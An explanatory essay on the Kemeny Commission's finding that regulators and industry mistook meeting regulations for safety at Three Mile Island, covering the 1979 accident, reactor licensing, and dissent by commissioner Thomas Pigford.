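# The Kemeny Commission's finding that regulatory compliance was mistaken for safety

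## The Three Mile Island accident, the Kemeny Commission and reactor licensing in 1979

President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member Kemeny Commission in April 1979 to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. One of the station's two reactors had partly melted down two weeks earlier. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the panel, whose formal name was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). In its report of 30 October, the commission found that the nuclear industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe.

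The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as still the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, who was the NRC's historian but wrote independently of it, called the accident the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It killed nobody, but it was important to regulation partly because the damaged reactor was nearly new and had a valid operating licence, which the NRC had issued less than fourteen months before.

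### How water cools the reactor

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States. Uranium fuel in the reactor's core heats water, which large pumps drive around a closed loop called the primary system. Pressure roughly 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps the water liquid at around 600°F (315°C). The hot water runs through thousands of thin tubes inside two steam generators. Separate water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The spent steam then condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators can no longer carry away the core's heat, and the primary system grows hotter within seconds.

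The fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down. Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction almost at once, but the radioactive products already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 per cent of the heat at full power, or well over 100 megawatts in a reactor the size of Unit 2. It falls with time, but for days afterwards the fuel will overheat and break up unless water covers it.

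The first of four pieces of equipment that matter here is the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the primary system, with water in the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. Operators control the pressure of the whole system by using heaters to expand the cushion and sprays to shrink it. They dread "going solid", when water fills the tank and the cushion disappears, because a small change in temperature or flow can then cause a violent swing in pressure.

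The relief valve sits at the top of the pressurizer. It opens automatically when the pressure climbs too high, lets steam out into a drain tank, and should shut when the pressure falls. The block valve is behind it on the same pipe, and the operators can close it from the control room if the relief valve leaks or sticks. High-pressure injection is a set of emergency pumps that can force water into the primary system while it is still under pressure. The pumps start automatically when the pressure drops too far, since falling pressure usually means that water is escaping.

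The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. The designers had seen no need for one, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer instead. According to the NRC, they assumed that if there was enough water in the pressurizer, there was enough over the core too.

This inference fails when there is a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Steam rushes out and the pressure drops, so water elsewhere in the loop begins to boil. The bubbles push water up into the pressurizer, and an operator who sees the level rising on the gauge concludes that the system is getting too full when it is actually losing water.

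### The morning of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 was running at 97 per cent of full power when its main feedwater pumps stopped, about half a minute after 4 a.m. The NRC still describes the cause only as a mechanical or electrical failure in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The turbine shut down automatically. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the pressure in the primary system rose, and about three seconds into the accident the relief valve opened, as designed. A few seconds later the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. The fault was fairly ordinary, and the plant's systems had handled it up to this point.

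The pressure fell, and about thirteen seconds in, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had gone off. Nobody in the room knew that water and steam were pouring out of the primary system.

A second fault was that closed valves on both backup feedwater lines kept water from reaching the steam generators, even though the backup pumps had started. An operator discovered this and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The Commission concluded that the delay had made little difference to the damage, though it had distracted the operators at a bad moment.

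About two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, and the pumps began sending some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary system. This was the right response to a leak and would have been enough. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising fast, for the reason given above, and the operators thought the system was about to fill completely with water. Within a few minutes they had shut off one pump and throttled the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, so more water was leaving the system than entering it.

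The leak continued for over two hours. Water collected in the basement of the reactor building and the pipe behind the relief valve stayed hot, both signs of a leak, but the operators had other explanations for each. Shortly after five o'clock, the pumps that circulate the primary water began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. To prevent damage, the operators turned off two of the pumps, then the other two at 5:41. Without the flow, the steam and water separated, and the water settled lower in the vessel.

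By about 6:15 the top of the core was out of the water. The metal tubes that hold the uranium fuel, called cladding, overheated and reacted with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. At 6:22 the staff closed the block valve and stopped the leak, two hours and twenty-two minutes after it began. They still did not understand how much water had been lost, and almost another hour passed before they increased high-pressure injection to replace it. They did not have a circulating pump running again and the core under reliable cooling until evening.

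For the next four days neither the plant's managers nor federal and state officials knew how serious the accident was. On Friday 30 March the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and many thousands of other people left too. Over the weekend some NRC officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, but the vessel did not contain the oxygen needed for an explosion.

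The accident could have been stopped if the valve had closed, if an operator had closed the block valve in the first few minutes, or if the crew had left the injection pumps alone. Other investigators concluded from this that the basic cause was operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the emergency cooling had been left on, but it considered operator error a shallow explanation. It asked why trained people had done the wrong thing, and it pointed to their training, to confusing procedures, and to an engineer's warning thirteen months earlier that had not led to new instructions for operators.

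### Damage, radiation and cost

Nobody could look inside the reactor in 1979, so the Commission estimated the damage from instrument readings and calculations. The extent of the damage became clear only after engineers removed the vessel head in July 1984. About half of the core had melted. Unit 2 never ran again. Workers began removing the fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990, by which time they had removed 99 per cent of it, according to the NRC. By August 1993 they had also processed 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water.

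Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment, the gas-tight building around the reactor. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the surrounding area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the normal background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and the natural background in that part of Pennsylvania gives 100 to 125 a year. A person who stood at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. A few workers inside the plant received larger doses, and three of them exceeded the NRC's quarterly limit.

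The NRC was reporting on an accident under its own supervision, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found that the accident had negligible effects on physical health. So did the Commission, which had no reason to protect the NRC and criticized it elsewhere. The Commission judged that the main harm to health was mental stress.

Estimates of the accident's cost vary. The Commission put it at about $1 billion to nearly $2 billion, including replacement electricity and repairs to the plant, which its owners never made. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page incident summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists $973 million without a breakdown. That figure may cover only the cleanup, which is usually estimated at about $1 billion. The summary classifies the accident as a "near miss", with no deaths or injuries. The label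 is a fair description of what happened to the public, but it is odd given that the reactor had to be written off.

### How a plant got its licence

Until 1975 one federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics in and out of Congress thought it could not do both honestly. Congress split the agency up in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which took effect on 19 January 1975. Research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and inspection went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Much of the NRC's staff and nearly all of its rules came from the Atomic Energy Commission, so in 1979 the four-year-old NRC still had many of the old agency's habits.

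Congress also required GAO, its auditing arm, to report on the new agency's performance within sixty months of the date the act took effect. The review was therefore due in January 1980 regardless of the accident at Three Mile Island. GAO's report recommended improvements to the NRC.

A utility that wanted to run a reactor needed the agency's approval twice. It first applied for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary safety analysis, which described the site, the proposed design and the accidents the plant would have to withstand. The agency's staff reviewed the analysis, a standing committee of outside experts gave a separate opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. The utility could then start building, often with much of the detailed design unfinished.

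Years later, with the plant nearly complete, the utility applied for an operating licence and submitted a final safety analysis. The staff and the expert committee reviewed the application again, but this time the agency held a hearing only if an affected party asked for one or the agency itself chose to. The Atomic Energy Commission granted Unit 2's construction permit in November 1969, and the NRC granted its operating licence in February 1978. The licensee was Metropolitan Edison, a Pennsylvania utility, and Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor and its steam system.

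At each stage, the applicant had to show that the plant met the NRC's published requirements. The utility and its suppliers produced documents and calculations, and the NRC staff checked them. The NRC did not design reactors or build a test version of each one.

The rule on emergency cooling, for example, required an applicant to assume that a pipe carrying cooling water had broken, calculate with an acceptable computer model how hot the fuel cladding would become, and show that the temperature would stay below 2,200°F. An applicant with a satisfactory calculation had met that requirement. Applicants had to meet a great many other requirements, on subjects ranging from the strength of the containment to quality-control records.

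Compliance here means meeting such written requirements to get or keep a licence. Before the NRC issued an operating licence, the regulations required it to find reasonable assurance both that the plant could run without endangering the public and that the utility would run it in compliance with the rules. The first finding would be redundant if compliance guaranteed safety. So, at least on paper, the NRC certified more than compliance when it licensed Unit 2. The Kemeny Commission's staff spent a good part of their time examining how much more the NRC looked at in practice.

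Once a plant was running, NRC inspectors checked whether the utility kept to the operating limits that came with its licence, called technical specifications. In 1979 most of these inspectors were based elsewhere and visited the plants. The NRC could station resident inspectors at plants from 1977, but the programme was still new. Today, the NRC reports, each US plant has at least two inspectors who live nearby and work only on that plant.

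### The Commission and its inquiry

Carter set up the Commission by executive order on 11 April 1979. He asked for a technical account of the accident and its causes, an analysis of the utility's role, assessments of the emergency response and of how well officials had kept the public informed, and recommendations. He also asked for an evaluation of the NRC's licensing, inspection, operation and enforcement procedures "as applied to this facility". The Commission read its charge on the NRC as very broad and examined how the agency worked in general, although the quoted words, read strictly, limit the inquiry to the NRC's handling of one plant.

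The order excluded full-time employees of the executive branch, and the members had varied backgrounds. Kemeny had worked at Los Alamos as a young man and later as a research assistant to Albert Einstein. Bruce Babbitt was governor of Arizona, Patrick Haggerty had run Texas Instruments, and Lloyd McBride was president of the United Steelworkers. Harry McPherson was a Washington lawyer, Anne Trunk lived in Middletown, and Russell Peterson headed the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. Five others worked at universities: Carolyn Lewis, a former reporter who taught journalism; Paul Marks, a physician; Cora Marrett, a sociologist; Theodore Taylor, who lectured in engineering at Princeton; and Thomas Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley.

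Pigford was the only commissioner with a post in nuclear engineering. This made the Commission independent of the industry it was judging, and it also made the members rely heavily on their staff for the technical work.

The Commission's staff grew to more than sixty, including engineers, physicians, sociologists, lawyers and journalists. Many were on loan from government agencies, particularly NASA. They worked in task forces, each handling part of the President's charge under a panel of commissioners. The final report was due six months after the first meeting, but the work started slowly. Congress did not pass the law that let the Commission issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony until 21 May, and both the chief counsel and the head of the technical staff changed during the summer.

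The Commission held twelve days of public hearings. Its staff took more than 150 depositions (formal interviews under oath) and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. They also commissioned computer analyses of the accident from national laboratories and studied the coverage in 43 newspapers. The results fill more than thirty staff reports, and much of the evidence for the Commission's judgments is there rather than in its fairly short main report.

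The inquiry into the NRC was a small part of this operation. Three attorneys in the chief counsel's office took 60 depositions, which is a respectable number for so small a team in half a year but not many for an assessment of a whole federal agency. Lawyers who question officials under oath can establish who knew what, who was responsible for a decision and what the officials thought their job was. They are less well placed to measure how often the agency's reviews caught real hazards, or to compare the NRC with regulators elsewhere.

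The Commission said it had not examined the whole nuclear industry, military uses, the spread of nuclear weapons, waste disposal, or the mining and processing of fuel. It had not compared the risks of nuclear power with those of other energy sources, or tried to settle how safe is safe enough. It took no position on whether the country should go on building reactors, at a time when 72 were operating and another 92 had construction permits. It did not claim that its recommendations, each approved by a majority of its members, would be enough to make nuclear power safe.

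The most important of these limits for the finding about regulation concerns the industry. The Commission called for fundamental changes in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry, but it included the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". It had studied one utility and that utility's main suppliers in depth. It knew about the other operators mostly through the NRC, whose standards applied to all of them. The Commission therefore had direct evidence about the regulator but largely inferred how dozens of other utilities thought about safety.

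## What the Commission meant by equating compliance with safety

The Commission stated its finding about compliance several times in its report, in slightly different words each time. Some versions require far more evidence to support than others.

The best-known statement of the finding is in the overview that opens the report. After noting "a preoccupation with regulations", the Presidential Commission on Three Mile Island wrote: "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." The sentence doesn't specify who equated them, but the Commission probably meant the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, because in the previous sentence it wrote that all of them had to put "immense efforts" into making sure that the plant complied. In the same paragraph, it wrote that regulations alone cannot assure safety, and that very voluminous and complex ones can be "a negative factor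 in nuclear safety". In its view, safety comes from "an absorbing concern with safety".

Later in the overview, when the Commission discussed the NRC, it described only the effect of the agency's rules on the industry. It said this vast body of rules tended to "focus industry attention narrowly on the meeting of regulations" rather than on a systematic concern for safety.

In finding G.1, the first on the NRC, the Commission concluded that the agency was so "preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given overall safety its main attention. In finding G.8.c, the Commission concluded that the NRC's reliance on the label "safety-related" for certain equipment had caused the agency to miss important problems and had led the industry to "merely comply" with the rules and to "equate that compliance with operational safety".

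Recommendation B.1, addressed to the utility and its suppliers, has the mildest wording. The Commission wrote that merely meeting a government regulation "does not guarantee safety", so the industry should also set and police its own standards.

### Four claims in one finding

B.1 contains the insufficiency claim, that a plant can meet every requirement and still be unsafe. This is the strongest of the claims, partly because it asserts so little. No finite list of requirements can cover everything that might go wrong in a machine as complicated as a reactor, and few people at the NRC would have denied this.

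The Commission also had good evidence for this finding. Kemeny presented some of it to a joint hearing of House and Senate subcommittees on 31 October 1979, the day after the report came out. According to the transcript, U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), he told them that the plant's operators had scored well above the national average on the NRC's examination, yet felt that their training had left them "totally unprepared" for the accident. He also cited emergency planning. The NRC had analysed "horrendous" accidents and arrived at a planning zone of two miles, but during the much less serious accident at Three Mile Island there were recommendations to evacuate people as far as 20 miles away.

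The displacement claim is stronger, holding that people who concentrate on meeting requirements stop paying attention to safety itself. The overview and G.1 both contain this claim. It is the core of the finding because it turns a remark about the limits of rules into a criticism of how the NRC and the industry behaved. To support it, the Commission needed to know what people had focused on, what they had neglected, and whether their focus explained the neglect.

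In his testimony, Kemeny described the problem as one of organizations and their attitudes. When Senator Jennings Randolph asked whether nuclear plants were safe, Kemeny agreed that they were and added, "It is just the people who run them that are not safe, sir." But he told another questioner that the Commission did not blame the operators, because nobody can follow procedures they don't know. Much of the problem, in his view, lay in private companies, so he doubted that the Commission or even Congress could cure it completely. This implies that new regulations alone would not be enough.

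G.8.c adds the claim that the NRC's own process had produced this attitude in the industry. The evidence came mostly from one utility, which is thin support for a claim about the whole industry. But even Thomas Pigford, who disputed G.8.c, thought the NRC encouraged mere compliance by imposing technically unreasonable rules.

The weakest claim is that voluminous rules can make plants less safe. This could plausibly happen, because engineers who are doing compliance paperwork are not looking for hazards. But the Commission did not offer evidence that it was happening at American reactors in 1979, such as a count of the hours that plant staff spent on paperwork or a comparison between plants under heavier and lighter regulation. Paul Marks, the physician on the Commission, made the same conjecture when he told Congress that too much emphasis on regulation "may be counterproductive".

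The claim also fits awkwardly with the Commission's own recommendations. Kemeny asked Congress for higher standards for licensees, periodic intensive reviews of their performance and approved emergency plans before any new licence, all of which would have given utilities more requirements to meet. The Commission could reply that it objected to narrow and complicated rules, not demanding ones, and the phrase "narrowly prescribed" in the overview supports that reading. But then the fault is in how the NRC wrote its rules, much more than in how many it had.

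### The argument step by step

The Commission did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the overview and findings imply one:

1. The NRC's requirements covered only part of what could go wrong at a plant.
2. The NRC and the utility took the meeting of those requirements as proof that the plant was safe.
3. As a result, they paid too little attention to dangers that the requirements did not cover.
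4. One of those neglected dangers turned a minor incident into a serious accident on 28 March 1979.

If all four are true, treating compliance as safety helped cause the accident. It also follows that the NRC could not solve the problem just by adding the missing requirements, because everyone would go on neglecting whatever the new list left out.

The first premise is that following the rules of 1979 was not enough to make a plant safe, and the evidence for it is good. Regulators and the industry had closely studied the sudden break of a huge pipe and assumed they need not worry much about smaller failures. Harry McPherson, the Commission's Washington lawyer, told Congress that the accident had come from a "little bitty" leak that people thought they had covered by preparing for a large one.

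The fourth premise is not very controversial either. Pigford, like the rest of the Commission, thought that the accident would have been minor without the human errors. Kemeny told Congress that it would also have been minor if someone had followed any one of several matters "through to the end". He was referring to earlier warnings, which suggests that some people already knew about the neglected danger.

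The middle premises are harder to establish. The second is about what people believed, which the Commission mostly had to infer from what they did. One of Kemeny's examples illustrates this inference. The NRC sorted accidents into classes and didn't examine the most severe, class IX, in licensing because it considered them too improbable. When Senator Gary Hart asked whether licensing should now take them into account, Kemeny replied that the NRC had viewed Three Mile Island as a class IX accident, "defined as an accident that cannot happen". He paraphrased the definition loosely, but his point is fair. An official used to leaving such accidents out of a review may come to think of them as impossible, although the category was only a decision about what to review.

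However, the Commission offered another explanation for the complacency. It wrote that the belief that plants were sufficiently safe "grew into a conviction" after many years without known harm to any member of the public. People could reach this conviction from the accident record without thinking about regulations. Representative Morris Udall, who co-chaired the hearing, seems to have reasoned this way. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, he had begun to accept the industry's assurances before the accident, and he mentioned the 400 reactor-years of operation without a death. If officials at the NRC and the utilities reasoned similarly, they were overconfident because of a good record, and would have remained so even if the rules had been short and simple.

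In its overview, the Presidential Commission on Three Mile Island called the preoccupation with equipment, and the resulting neglect of the people who run it, the "most serious" mindset it had found. It did not say this about the preoccupation with regulations, which suggests that the compliance finding was not its main diagnosis of the accident. The two preoccupations could be connected, since people who think mainly about equipment will write rules mainly about equipment. The bias towards equipment would then explain why the requirements had the gaps they did, and the faith in compliance would explain why so few people looked for them.

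Whether people knew about the dangers they neglected matters for the third premise. Ignorance is enough to explain why nobody dealt with a danger that nobody had thought of. Displacement means that people knew of a danger and left it alone because no requirement covered it. GAO's September 1980 review, *Three Mile Island*, compared eight investigations of the accident. It reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy. So ignorance does not explain those cases. But GAO's evidence does not settle whether the NRC supposed that a compliant plant must be safe or only misjudged how likely the dangers were.

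### Fraud, bias and missing rules

Three other failures can look much like the one the Commission described, but each has a different remedy.

Fraud is a different problem from mistaking compliance for safety. A utility that falsifies its records is not complying, so its accident is not evidence about whether compliance is enough. The Commission's finding does not depend on any dishonesty. When Representative Peter Kostmayer asked whether Metropolitan Edison had deliberately misled the public during the accident, Kemeny answered that the Commission had not really addressed the question, because it had been more concerned with how confused everyone was. In 1984 the company did plead guilty to one charge and no contest to six others in a federal case about falsified leak-rate tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Honest tests might have obliged it to shut the reactor down and find the leaks.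 Fraud of this kind has to be investigated and punished however good the rules are.

The Commission separately criticized the NRC for favoring the industry. It thought that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old promotional philosophy survived at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience first. Pigford objected that weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefit is not in itself evidence of such a philosophy. Bias towards the industry is a different fault from equating compliance with safety. A biased regulator sees a danger and tolerates it for the industry's sake, while a regulator that equates compliance with safety may be strict, independent and sincere and still not see the danger. Making the agency more independent would help with bias but might do nothing to stop it from mistaking compliance for safety.

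The Commission's finding is hardest to distinguish from the claim that the rules were merely incomplete. If the accident came only from missing requirements, the NRC could have solved the problem by requiring every applicant to analyse slow leaks and every operator to practise responding to them. But if the displacement claim is true, and compliance had taken the place of attention to safety, those requirements would have dealt only with slow leaks, and the next accident would have come from some other danger the rules didn't cover.

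A single accident cannot decide between these two explanations, because under either one it would happen in a gap in the rules. They differ on what happens when someone points out a gap. If the rules are merely incomplete, the warning should get a fairly quick response, since everyone involved wants to be safe and now knows what to fix. If compliance has replaced safety as the aim, the warning will tend to get lost, because nobody has a duty to act on it.

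### The plant also broke the rules

A serious objection to using Three Mile Island as evidence that compliance is not enough is that the plant did not comply. In the autumn of 1979 the NRC proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the most the law allowed, for safety violations, according to *Energy*, Time's article on the Commission's report. The Commission also recorded several breaches of the plant's rules.

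The most important breach concerned the relief valve. The utility's own procedure required operators to close the block valve if the temperature in the pipe behind the relief valve went above 130°F (54°C). The pipe had been hotter than that for weeks before the accident, but the block valve was still open. The closed valves on the backup feedwater lines were another breach, since the plant was supposed to have backup feedwater available whenever it was running. The Commission could not establish for certain why those valves were closed. The utility had also sent the NRC deficient reports of earlier events at the plant and had not carried out its quality assurance plan as written.

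A critic could reasonably conclude that the NRC's rules were never fairly tested at Unit 2, and that the lesson of the accident is to enforce them.

Full compliance might have helped prevent the accident, but only indirectly. Better event reports and a working quality assurance programme might have led someone to notice a problem and correct it beforehand. The closed feedwater valves added little to the damage, so keeping them open would have made little difference.

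If the block valve had been closed on 28 March, the relief valve could have stuck open without letting any water escape. The pressure would have climbed higher in the first few seconds, and the safety valves, which open at a higher pressure, might have lifted instead. But the same kind of leak would have followed only if one of those had also stuck open. Obeying the procedure might not have kept the block valve closed, because the earlier leak could have been coming from a safety valve, and closing the block valve would not have stopped that. Still, the accident quite possibly would not have happened if the staff had followed the procedure.

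The violation also made the open relief valve harder to recognize during the accident. A hot pipe was one of the best signs that the valve was open, but the plant had tolerated the violation for weeks and the operators had grown used to the heat. When they saw high temperatures that morning, they attributed them to the leak they already knew about.

The fourth premise therefore needs correcting. A danger outside the requirements was not enough on its own to turn the incident into an accident, and a broken rule probably contributed too. But the objection does not apply to the crew's most damaging action, cutting back high-pressure injection. Kemeny told Congress that the operators had not learned to concentrate on keeping the water in the reactor from boiling, and did not realize that they ought to be "pouring in all the water they can". They had passed the NRC's examination without learning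 this. The Commission called the utility's training programme "shallow", although Time noted that it met the NRC's regulations.

A closed block valve at Unit 2 would not have protected any other plant. A similar incident had already happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same reactor supplier, and a relief valve could have stuck open again at some plant whose pipe had been cool the day before. The crew would then have faced the same misleading water level with much the same preparation. Full compliance might well have prevented the accident of 28 March 1979, but it would not have made crews better prepared for the next stuck valve.

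The objection therefore weakens the displacement claim but not the insufficiency claim. A company that confused safety with following the rules should at least have been good at following them, and Metropolitan Edison was not. In a separate statement printed with the U.S. Congress transcript, Bruce Babbitt quoted the Commission's conclusion that the company lacked "sufficient knowledge, expertise and personnel" to run or maintain the plant adequately. On that evidence, the simplest account is that the utility was not very competent, and it is not obvious that an obsession with regulations had anything to do with that.

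The claim can be defended if compliance means what a company shows the regulator to get and keep a licence. The quality assurance plan fits this reading well, because the utility had a plan on paper but did not carry it out. So does Babbitt's complaint that the NRC had assumed any utility wanting to run a reactor was able to. People at the company and the agency could then have taken the licence as proof that the plant was safe, while paying little attention to whether the staff did what the documents required. This claim is narrower than the one in the overview, but it fits the facts at Unit 2 better. It is also more worrying in one respect, because people could go on believing a plant was safe after it had stopped meeting the requirements that were supposed to justify that belief.

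The Commission evidently did not think that utilities were following the rules too carefully, since Kemeny asked Congress for a much stronger inspection and enforcement office at the NRC and for regular checks on whether utilities were complying with their licences. An inspector with more time and authority might have noticed the hot pipe and had the block valve closed, but would have found nothing wrong with the operators' examination results.

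## What the licence review did not examine

The Commission's argument starts from the claim that a plant could meet every licensing requirement and still have serious dangers that nobody at the NRC had reviewed. As evidence, the Commission described how the agency decided which equipment to examine and which accidents applicants had to analyse, and what inspectors did at the plants. Pigford, the member best placed to catch technical mistakes, disputed several of these findings in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* and caught a few mistakes.

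### The safety-related label

A reactor like Unit 2 has thousands of valves, pumps, switches and gauges, too many for the NRC's reviewers to study one by one, so they concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". According to Pigford, the NRC required this label for anything the plant needed to prevent a serious accident or limit its effects. Labelled equipment had to meet documented requirements for quality, testing and redundancy (having a spare that can do the same job), and it had to work in the conditions an accident would create.

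The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment not labelled "safety-related" did not have to go through the licensing review, meet the NRC's design criteria, be testable or have a backup. Inspectors did not ordinarily look at it either. Pigford gave a milder account, in which unlabelled equipment still had to meet requirements suited to its normal function, and the NRC reviewed it to see whether any of it should be labelled. Both accounts could be right, because deciding whether a valve needs the label takes much less review than finding out whether it will work.

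The utility first decided what to label, and the NRC then approved the list or asked for changes. The Commission found no precise criteria for the choice. The utility had an obvious reason to keep the list short, since every label meant more paperwork, more testing and perhaps a second pump. But the Commission did not accuse Metropolitan Edison of leaving things off to save money, and honest people working from a vague definition could have left the same gaps.

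The label also affected how the utility ran and maintained the plant. Metropolitan Edison did not apply its quality assurance programme to the maintenance of unlabelled equipment or to the procedures for using it, and the Commission counted this among the deficiencies that had made Unit 2 less safe to run. The staff were using a list drawn up for the NRC's review to decide where to take care. This is some of the better evidence for the displacement claim, because a relief valve needs good maintenance whatever its label.

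The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own engineers seem to have had doubts about the list as well. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* recommends a review of safety classifications.

### The relief valve and the block valve

Neither of the two valves that mattered most in the accident of 28 March 1979 was classified as "safety-related". The Commission reported that the relief valve and the block valve behind it were each exempt because the other was there.

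The argument for not labelling the relief valve is that operators can close the block valve and stop the leak if the relief valve sticks open. The argument for not labelling the block valve is that if it fails to close, no water escapes as long as the relief valve shuts properly. Each argument is sensible on its own, but each assumes that the other valve works. Because both were accepted, nobody had to show that either valve was reliable, a problem that labelling just one of them would have solved.

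The block valve can stop a leak from a stuck relief valve only if an operator decides to close it, and an operator who thinks the relief valve is already shut has no reason to. At Unit 2, the misleading light in the control room hid the relief valve's failure and so took away the second defence too. Suppose, for illustration, that the relief valve sticks open once in every 50 openings and the block valve fails to stop the leak once in every 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a lasting leak follows one opening in 5,000. For a crew misled by the light, the chance is close to one in 50.

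Pigford pointed to a rule that seems to close the gap. An applicant analysing an accident could not assume that active equipment, which has to move or switch on, would work unless it was labelled safety-related. The applicant therefore could not count on the block valve and had to show that labelled equipment could deal with a stuck relief valve. At Unit 2 it could, because high-pressure injection started automatically and would have kept the core covered if the operators had left it running.

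This is a good defence of the plant's design but a weaker one of how the utility and the NRC classified its equipment. Each valve had escaped the label because someone was counting on the other unlabelled valve, which is the kind of assumption the rule was supposed to forbid. The rule also covers only equipment that fails to help, such as a relief valve that does not open when the pressure rises, so that the safety valves have to take over. It does not cover a relief valve that opens and stays open, which starts a new accident.

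Pigford also thought the NRC had failed to recognize how often ordinary equipment might fail in a way that triggered the emergency systems, but he thought this had nothing to do with the label. That seems too generous, because reviewers used the list to decide which equipment to examine closely, and it omitted a valve that could drain the reactor.

On 29 March 1978, less than two months after licensing Unit 2, the NRC had an early chance to reconsider the design when the relief valve failed open following an electrical fault. The utility later installed the indicator light that misled the crew during the March 1979 accident. The NRC's inspection office considered the 1978 event and judged the design acceptable.

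The office's answer was probably correct if it was asking whether the design met the requirements. The valve was not classified as safety-related, so the strict design criteria did not apply to it, and the plant had emergency pumps to make up for a leak. This is stronger evidence for the Commission's first step than the circular reasoning about the two valves, which might never have had practical consequences. Here the failure happened at the plant itself, and the NRC still found nothing that the utility was obliged to change.

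### Single-failure analysis

The NRC also limited which combinations of failures an applicant had to consider. In a single-failure analysis, the applicant shows that the plant can cope if something starts an accident and one more component then fails.

Considering only single failures has practical advantages. A plant with 1,000 important components has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. The rule also requires designers to include spares, since a safety system with only one pump cannot work if that pump fails.

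The rule's flaw is that it counts failures regardless of how likely they are. If a fault happens once a year and leads to an accident only when two components then fail, each with a chance of one in 50, that accident will happen about once in 2,500 years. A pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years is four times rarer, but a single-failure analysis would cover it and leave out the more common accident.

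The Commission complained that applicants did not have to analyse "what happens when two systems or components fail independently of each other". It added that Three Mile Island was a multiple-failure accident. Pigford answered that the Commission had misunderstood a badly named rule. As he described it, the applicant had to assume all of the following:

1. Any credible component failure starts the accident.
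2. The plant loses either all of its external power or all of its internal power.
3. The one active component whose failure would do the most harm also fails.

That makes at least three failures. The applicant had to count a component's failure and any failures it caused as a single failure. The rule also applied to each safety system separately, so each one had to be able to keep working after a failure of its own.

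Pigford was right about the count, and the Commission's wording was too sweeping. But the rule fixed one of the three failures as a loss of power, so the applicant could not freely choose all three. Power was never lost on 28 March. The plant lost its main feedwater, the valves on the backup lines were closed, the relief valve stuck, and then the crew cut back the injection pumps.

The closed feedwater valves made little difference to the damage. The other equipment failures were a lost feedwater supply and one stuck valve, which is an initiating event plus a single failure. The hardware failures therefore hardly went beyond single-failure analysis. If the NRC had required applicants to analyse two independent component failures, the applicants would probably have found that the injection pumps could still keep the core covered, and ended their analysis there.

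The analysis left out the crew. By Pigford's account, the safety analyses ignored the operators' actual lack of training and the poor procedures they had to work with, and the NRC had not thought enough about operators' ability to defeat a safety system. This explanation fits the accident better than the Commission's complaint about multiple failures. It also supports the Commission's larger point, since it means an applicant could satisfy the rule with calculations in which nobody turned off the pumps.

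### Large breaks and small breaks

The NRC's emphasis on the sudden break of a huge pipe also shaped its licensing reviews. The Kemeny Commission found that, before the accident, the NRC had given too little attention in these reviews to leaks the size of the one at Unit 2 and to how likely such leaks were.

The NRC's reason for the omission was that it thought safety systems designed for a large break would necessarily be good enough for a small one. The technical staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported this in the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, based on the sworn testimony of Robert Budnitz, an NRC research official.

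The assumption is reasonable for the quantity of water, because pumps that can keep up with a large leak should be able to keep up with a small one. But a small break affects pressure differently. A large break empties the system in seconds, so the pressure collapses and pumps that work only at low pressure can flood the core. In a small break the pressure stays fairly high, and for a long time only the high-pressure pumps can get water in.

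The crew also has more to do in a small break than in a large one. A large break is unmistakable and is over so quickly that automatic systems have to do nearly everything. A small break lasts for hours, so the operators have to work out what is happening and have plenty of time to make mistakes. If the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the water level they rely on will be misleading, as Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out before the accident. A successful large-break calculation could therefore show that the pumps were big enough, but not that the crew would leave them on.

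Pigford objected that engineers had already analysed and predicted accidents of this type. He agreed that small breaks needed more analysis and planning but saw no reason for new fears about reactors. He also warned against blaming the emphasis on large breaks for everything that surprised the operators. They were unprepared for the hydrogen that formed in the core, for instance, but an analysis of a break of any size will predict a lot of hydrogen if the emergency water is cut as severely as it was at Unit 2.

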